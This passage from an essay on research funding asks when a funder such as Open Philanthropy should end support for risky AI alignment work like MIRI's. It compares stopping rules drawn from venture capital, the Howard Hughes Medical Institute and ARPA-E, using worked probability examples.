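Unsound agendas also produce papers, theorems and talks, which the model leaves out. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, studied a risky machine that pays out either often or seldom, so a single success doesn't prove which kind it is. Suppose sound groups publish something impressive once every five years on average and unsound groups once every ten. One impressive paper then doubles the odds that a group is sound, raising a 10% chance to 18%. Four years without one lowers it to 6.9%, compared with 4.8% when unsound groups produce nothing. The grant that began at three times the bar now stays above it for about twelve years without an impressive paper. If unsound groups publish such papers almost as often as sound ones, the funder learns little from either a paper or the lack of one.

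If a group drops its agenda after five years without results and starts another, the model would again give the new one a 10% chance of being sound. That is too high, because the failure is evidence about the judgment of the people who chose the agenda. Suppose half of all groups have good judgment and 20% of their agendas are sound, while the other half never find a sound one. The chance that the next agenda is sound then drops from 10% to 8.9% after one failure and to 6.8% after three. It takes eight failures to push a new agenda below the bar in the earlier example, so a funder that backs people through changes of direction needs some other way to decide when it has been wrong about them.

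The largest omission is that alignment research has a deadline. It has to be ready before the systems it is meant for, and waiting 58 years for a slow agenda makes no sense if those systems arrive in 20.

A deadline affects whether to start a grant as well as when to stop it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that it becomes too late for research to help, and that a sound agenda helps only if it produces a visible result before then. A sound fast agenda produces one in time with probability 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. For a slow one, the probability is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.05), or 29%. The fast grant that began at three times the bar now begins at 2.4 times, and ignoring option value, it should end after a little under five years without a visible result. The slow grant begins at 0.86 times the bar, so the funder shouldn't make it.

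Theory may help without any visible result, for example by training people who later solve the problem another way. But that is a different reason to make the grant, and it has its own signs of success. A funder that supports alignment research because powerful AI may come soon can't also excuse a grantee's lack of results by saying that good work takes half a century to produce them.

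## Rules for ending support, and how they perform

Venture capitalists, medical charities and government energy agencies also fund work that will probably fail, and they have more experience than alignment funders in ending support for it.

### Venture capital

Venture investors tie each round of a startup's funding to a milestone, such as proof that the technology works or that customers will buy the product, and can refuse to pay for the next round if the news is bad. Kerr and colleagues illustrate the value of this right with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $1,000 for a cost of $110, a gain of $890, so an investor should pay up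 to

0.10 × $890 = $89

for the experiment. This works only if the investor gives up the other nine times out of ten. Kerr and colleagues also describe research by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf which argues that organisations unable to end failing projects start less adventurous ones in the first place. If so, a hits-based funder needs a stopping rule more than a cautious funder does.

The experiment would be worth nothing if a good result raised the chance of success only to 1.05%, because the project would still cost $110 for an expected $105. Venture investors avoid fields where informative tests are slow or expensive. After putting a lot of money into biofuels and solar power, they learned that a startup had to build a large plant to prove its technology, and they largely moved on to energy software. An alignment funder can't move to an easier field without giving up its aim.

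Even with good tests, investors tend to continue too long. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, studied American venture investments from 1989 to 2004. Firms became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, although the expected returns fell with each round. Guler suggests that politics inside the firm and pressure from co-investors contributed. According to the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017), a venture firm that abandons its co-investors later finds it harder to invest alongside other firms that have worked with them.

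A companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007), found that a firm's experience and location helped explain how it handled failing companies, but not how it handled successful ones. Guler interprets this to mean that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress.

These investors still have advantages that alignment funders lack. They often bring in a new investor at each round, who has no earlier decision to defend. Their funds also have finite lives, as Montag, Haran Rosen and colleagues point out in *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, so a firm can't keep a hopeless company forever. Open Philanthropy had no such end date for MIRI, and the committee that set MIRI's later grants was made up of people who already knew the organisation. If professional investors hold on too long even with these advantages, a foundation should expect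 to do so more often.

### The Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds biomedical scientists under the slogan "people, not projects". *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research.

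An HHMI appointment typically lasts five years. To have it renewed, the scientist submits five papers and a short plan, then defends them before eminent scientists from outside HHMI. Anyone who loses the appointment still receives two years of funding while looking for other support. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. NIH's renewal reviewers are much less forgiving of failure.

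The comparison covered 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI had not chosen its investigators at random, so Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time. On their preferred estimate, HHMI support increased a scientist's papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work.

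The comparison can't separate the effects of HHMI's rules from those of everything else that came with the appointment. HHMI's scientists had more money and did not publish more papers per dollar. The judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The extra flops are evidence against the idea that HHMI simply picked future stars, since stars should not flop more often. The terms of the appointment probably explain some of the gain, but it is hard to say how much.

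For three years after appointment, the two groups' output was about the same, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. HHMI's reviews allowed for this. The first review ended 15.5% of appointments, and the scientist's recent achievements made no clear difference to the outcome. The second ended 28.3% of those that remained, and achievements mattered a great deal. In total,

1 − 0.845 × 0.717 = 0.39,

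so 39% of scientists had lost their appointments by the end of the second review. HHMI tolerated early failure, but it still removed about two in five of its scientists.

In Manso's theory, a funder who wants bold research should promise not to stop early, even when stopping looks sensible at the time, because researchers who fear the first review will choose safe work. This can be reconciled with the argument that boldness depends on being able to stop if the funder protects an initial period and becomes strict afterwards. Open Philanthropy did nearly the opposite with MIRI, setting its most specific conditions at the beginning.

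HHMI's approach also depends on evidence that alignment funders did not have. Its investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, so reviewers had plenty to judge. It looked for scientists who had already produced a major result independently of their mentors, and it could find expert reviewers with no stake in the programme.

### ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, supervises its projects much more closely. Its programme directors serve renewable three-year terms and have wide discretion over what to fund, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). They can change a project's milestones, budget and timetable while it is running. They can also quickly end a project that isn't progressing, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*.

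Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) uses the agency's internal records to study these interventions. Staff often changed projects, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff were cutting the weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work. Short-term outputs also don't show whether a project would have succeeded ten years later.

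A programme director can judge a battery by how much energy it stores, but no comparable measure existed for a theory of how a superintelligent machine should reason. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this style of management suits research that has a practical mission and deals with early-stage technologies. Recent work on monitoring language models fits that description better than MIRI's theory does.

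Fixed terms for staff are easier to copy. A director who inherits a project has less reason to defend it than the person who chose it. A foundation could also compile lessons from every project, including those it had terminated, as the National Academies' panel recommended to ARPA-E (reported in Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*). Open Philanthropy has published nothing like this about MIRI.

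### How Open Philanthropy has ended support

Open Philanthropy chose not to renew its grant for Haitian seasonal workers mostly because of the grant's results. Support for other grantees ended for reasons that had little to do with what they achieved.

A grant can fall below a funding bar because the bar has risen. In 2015 Open Philanthropy wanted its grants to do more good than giving cash to extremely poor people. The average American had about 100 times the income of the recipients, and Open Philanthropy assumed that an extra dollar was worth about 100 times as much to a recipient as to an average American. A grant that helped Americans therefore had to produce at least $100 of benefit for each dollar spent. By the end of 2018, GiveWell had found charities that it considered roughly 5 to 15 times better than giving cash, which suggested raising the bar to about $1,000 of benefit for each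 dollar.

Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* applied the new bar to 33 of its larger grants in American policy and scientific research, worth $73 million, using rough estimates that investigators had made before approval. All 33 passed the old bar, but only eight, worth about $32 million, passed the new one. The estimates were probably too high, because investigators made them for grants they already wanted to recommend.

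A grantee could therefore keep every promise and still lose its support because the funder had found a better use for the money. Open Philanthropy planned no rapid changes at that point. In 2021, largely because of the higher bar, it turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million in seed money. This worked like an exit grant, giving the staff and their grantees time to find other donors.

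In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) had already explained how to reduce support without disrupting other people's plans. Open Philanthropy would review its allocations about once a year. If it wanted to spend less on a cause, it would keep its giving steady while it reconsidered, then make reductions on a schedule. Its staff could lose confidence in a cause and soon regain it, and grantees could not plan around a funder that acted on every such change.

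The exits of 2024 were much more abrupt. Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, reportedly including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. It also decided against funding research on whether digital minds might deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to follow. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider work on digital minds again.

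These decisions reflected the donors' preferences and limited attention. Reputation can also matter, because a donor who funds controversial work may have to spend time defending it. Donors are entitled to consider these factors, but if they don't explain why they stopped funding the research, other funders may wrongly conclude that it failed.

Suppose 10% of projects are sound, and a funder drops 30% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones for lack of progress. If the funder gives that reason, a dropped project has a 3.6% chance of being sound. If it also drops a random fifth of all its projects for unrelated reasons and explains nothing, the chance is 6.6%. MIRI's grants appear to have ended without a published explanation, so other donors learned very little about its research from the ending.

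### Six possible rules

The table applies six stopping rules to MIRI as of 2018, when the reassessment Open Philanthropy had planned came due, and as of February 2020, when Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to the institute. The results are judgments based on public information, and the committee may have known more.

| Rule | MIRI in 2018 | MIRI in 2020 | Later success at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
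| Dated conditions | Stop on research, continue under the vague alternative | Stop on research | Ought's search tool, Redwood's work on control |
| Recorded forecasts | Probably continue | Probably stop | Redwood's work on control |
| Best alternative grant | Stop, judging by research alone | Stop, judging by research alone | Unusual work that starts slowly |
| Cap of half the budget | Continue | Continue with a smaller grant | Redwood's work on control |
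| Four-year term, then an exit grant | Continue | Exit grant | MIRI's public campaign, slow theoretical work |
| Judgment of the people | Continue | Continue | None of these |

Dated conditions work only if an outsider could apply the test and somebody has to apply it on the date. Open Philanthropy had a date, but the last of its conditions was too broad for MIRI to fail. If only the research conditions had counted, MIRI would probably have failed in 2018. It would have failed more clearly in 2020, after making its new work private and reporting disappointing results. A programme officer can evade this rule by renewing early, as happened in 2017, and a grantee can evade it by proposing conditions it controls, such as publishing four papers.

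A strict test of research progress would also have put Ought's support at risk in January 2020, before it built Elicit. The same test might have ended Redwood's support before it turned to AI control. A longer deadline would reduce this danger. Azoulay and colleagues describe how NIH reviewers urged Mario Capecchi in 1980 to abandon his plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his effort on it anyway and had strong evidence that it could work within four years, in time for his renewal. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. The deadline did him no harm because four years were enough and he was free to ignore the reviewers' advice.

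Forecasts should be about events that somebody can check before the renewal, because investors are poor at predicting final success. Kerr and colleagues studied a large, successful venture firm whose partners scored each startup when they first invested. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns, so they explained about 1% of the variation. The correlation is lower because the firm had already rejected the startups it liked least, but the partners could barely rank the ones they chose.

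If an investigator had predicted in 2016 that a leading machine learning researcher would be enthusiastic about MIRI's work within two years, the prediction would have come true in 2017 and supported continued funding. If the investigator had then predicted strong concrete results from the new project by the end of 2019, MIRI's own report would have counted against continuing.

A grant officer who wants to avoid embarrassment can forecast easy events, such as new hires, or give a result such low odds that no one is surprised when it doesn't happen. The funder therefore has to decide at the start what it will do if a forecast event doesn't happen, and have someone else score the forecasts.

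### Comparing grants and sharing the cost

A funder that compares each renewal with the best alternative needs a list of real alternatives and a common measure of their value. In 2016 Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other safety research it could support. Unless this view had changed, MIRI's research would have lost the comparison in both 2018 and 2020. Supporters could reply that the comparison should include MIRI's other contributions, but a program officer could cite similar contributions to justify renewing almost any grant.

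Officers can also appeal to hits. In its 2019 analysis, Open Philanthropy noted that one or two enormous successes might justify the whole portfolio, and that the dollar-weighted average of its 33 estimates was slightly above the new bar. But one grant, for research on malarial mosquitoes, accounted for more than half of the money in the eight grants that passed, so the average gives little support to the other grants.

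The best alternative may be to save the money. Karnofsky used the value of the "last dollar" to mean the good that saved money would eventually do. In one rough illustration, he imagined four independent developments, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one happens is 34%, so even if saved money were otherwise worthless, it would be worth 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a gift to those charities today. One of the four was AI becoming an urgent cause with billions of dollars' worth of opportunities. Coefficient Giving now expects to direct around $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants in 2026, so money saved in 2020 could have gone to experiments that were impossible when it was saved.

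A funder that compares grants too early can cut the work that hits-based giving is meant to support. Comparing HHMI's scientists with the prize winners after three years would have shown no advantage from HHMI's approach, although HHMI's scientists later produced far more of the most-cited papers.

A cap on one funder's share shifts part of the decision to other donors. If Open Philanthropy had refused to provide more than half of MIRI's budget, its support in 2020 would have been about $3.65 million a year instead of $4.38 million, which would have signalled doubt without ending the project. Its support in 2018 was near half of the budget. Karnofsky had a related policy in 2016. He didn't want to fill every promising group's funding gap, because other donors would then avoid the causes Open Philanthropy liked.

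The cap works only if the other donors decide independently and the large funder doesn't pay for the programmes that make the other grants. A group can also raise the cap by proposing a bigger budget, since the cap is half of that budget.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2024 that heavy reliance on Good Ventures was a structural risk. One organiser of smaller funding programmes complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to support, and had discouraged, his attempts to bring in more donors.

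Capping Open Philanthropy's share at half would have sharply reduced Redwood's funding. Other donors had given Redwood only slightly over $1 million by 2023, so Open Philanthropy could have given only about the same amount. That would have prevented what critics see as a good deal of waste, but it might also have prevented the work on control. New ideas often have only one willing donor, and hits-based giving exists partly to fund such ideas.

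### A fixed term

Under a fixed term, support ends on a known date unless someone makes a successful case for a new grant. The grantee also knows from the start that it will receive an exit grant. The other rules end support only if the funder notices a problem or loses interest, but a fixed term ends it even if everyone has stopped paying attention.

If MIRI's term had run from 2016 to 2020, Open Philanthropy would have had no reason to interrupt its work in 2018. In 2020 the default would have been an exit grant. MIRI was then receiving about $2.6 million a year from its two existing grants, so an exit grant at that rate would have cost about $5.2 million even if it lasted two years, the period HHMI allows. Open Philanthropy instead gave MIRI $7.7 million, and MIRI abandoned its main project within the year.

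A shorter exit grant might have made MIRI's later public campaign harder, since MIRI would have had less money while it reconsidered its strategy. But MIRI had other donors, so it would probably not have closed.

This rule has no effect if the funder makes an exception every time. The same staff can also get around it by starting a new organisation with a new term, or they can spend their last funded year raising money instead of doing research. If the funder allowed no exceptions, it would lose a lot of sound work, because nearly half of sound groups would have nothing to show after four years even in fast research, and nearly all of them would have nothing to show in slow research.

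The best version would let a group earn a new term if it met a condition written at the start, or if outside reviewers who had never supported it made a specific case for continuing. The research conditions of 2016 would have worked better as grounds for an exception in 2020 than as a test after two years. A funder of slow theoretical research could set a longer term, but it would have to defend that choice before the results were known.

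### Backing people

A rule that judged the people instead of their research agenda would have preserved funding for every later success in the table, because the staff of Ought, Redwood and MIRI all changed direction after disappointing work.

For the same reason, this rule would rarely have ended support. Open Philanthropy could have kept its good opinion of MIRI's staff no matter how many projects failed. A grantee can satisfy the rule by being candid and likeable, and an officer can satisfy it by relying on friends' opinions.

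A funder can support people without funding them forever, as HHMI did. Outside reviewers compared each scientist's achievements with what they expected of an exceptional scientist, and ended support for many. An alignment funder could ask similar reviewers to assess a group's last five years as a whole, including any abandoned agendas, and judge whether the group had used the money better than others could have. In 2020, MIRI would have had logical induction and some other public theory to show, along with work it had kept private. Reviewers might have disagreed about that record, but they would have had more than character to judge.

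### The cost of reassessment

Careful reviews take grantmakers' time, which can be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It has told applicants that hiring one fewer person usually delays millions of dollars in funding by a year. Some groups it thinks could use more money are waiting for someone to investigate them.

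At $30 million a year and about 2,000 working hours, a grantmaker handles $15,000 an hour. A 40-hour reassessment therefore delays $600,000 of other grants. If a year's delay reduces their value by a tenth, the reassessment costs the equivalent of $60,000. Suppose it has a 10% chance of revealing that a renewal would do only half as much good as the money could do elsewhere. For a $2 million renewal, the expected saving is

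0.10 × 0.5 × $2 million = $100,000,

which is worth the time. For a $500,000 renewal it is $25,000, which isn't. The renewal has to be about $1.2 million before the review pays for itself. If the grantmaker handles $100 million a year, it has to be $4 million.

On these figures, a funder should use quick tests for small grants and save thorough reviews for large ones. Open Philanthropy did the reverse with MIRI, at least in public. It examined MIRI's research at length before granting it $500,000, but published only a few lines to explain the $7.7 million grant. A long first review makes sense if it also guides later decisions, but by 2020 MIRI was working on a different project.

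A shortage of staff time also affects whether renewal or exit should be the default. Overworked staff will keep funding weak groups if renewal is automatic, but if exit is automatic they will lose good groups that nobody had time to make the case for. A funder that adopts fixed terms therefore has to set aside time for renewals or pay outsiders to review them. Ending a grant does less immediate good when the money would just sit in an account, though the funder can still spend it later.

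### Closing too soon

Some people worry that funders and founders have learned to end projects too readily. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous EA Forum post, discusses the closure of the Center for Effective Aid Policy, a charity that tried to improve how governments spend foreign aid. Its closing announcement won wide approval on the forum, but the writer thought the charity had been building expertise and relationships in a field where results take years. A project with a 20% chance of enormous success will usually look like a failure early on, and a community that applauds closures may encourage people to abandon such projects.

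In a reply, a representative of AIM, the charity incubator that had helped start the centre, argued that founders still kept weak projects going too long. The representative expected that, in a typical group of six new charities, it would do far more good to close the bottom two after two years and move their staff and money to the top two. Closing a third of the charities would be about double AIM's actual rate. The writer conceded that this made sense for a funder but doubted that it did for a founder. Jobs at the stronger charities attract very able applicants anyway, so moving the staff there may add less than moving the money.

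AIM's method depends on identifying the two weakest charities. If six alignment groups each have a 10% chance of being sound, and sound groups produce a visible result every five years on average, there is an 82% chance that none of the six will have a result after two years. The funder would then have to rank the groups by how well they wrote, how quickly they hired or how much it liked them. Closing the bottom third after two years would be a reasonable policy for charities that can count patients, but a poor one for theoretical research.

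Waiting longer makes the ranking somewhat better, but researchers will often know before their funder that an idea has failed. MIRI's leaders did in 2020, and they could say so without immediately losing their salaries because they had other money and general support. A researcher whose only grant would end on the day she admitted failure has a strong reason to ask for one more year. If the funder has promised her an exit grant, she can report the failure and still pay her staff while they look for other work.
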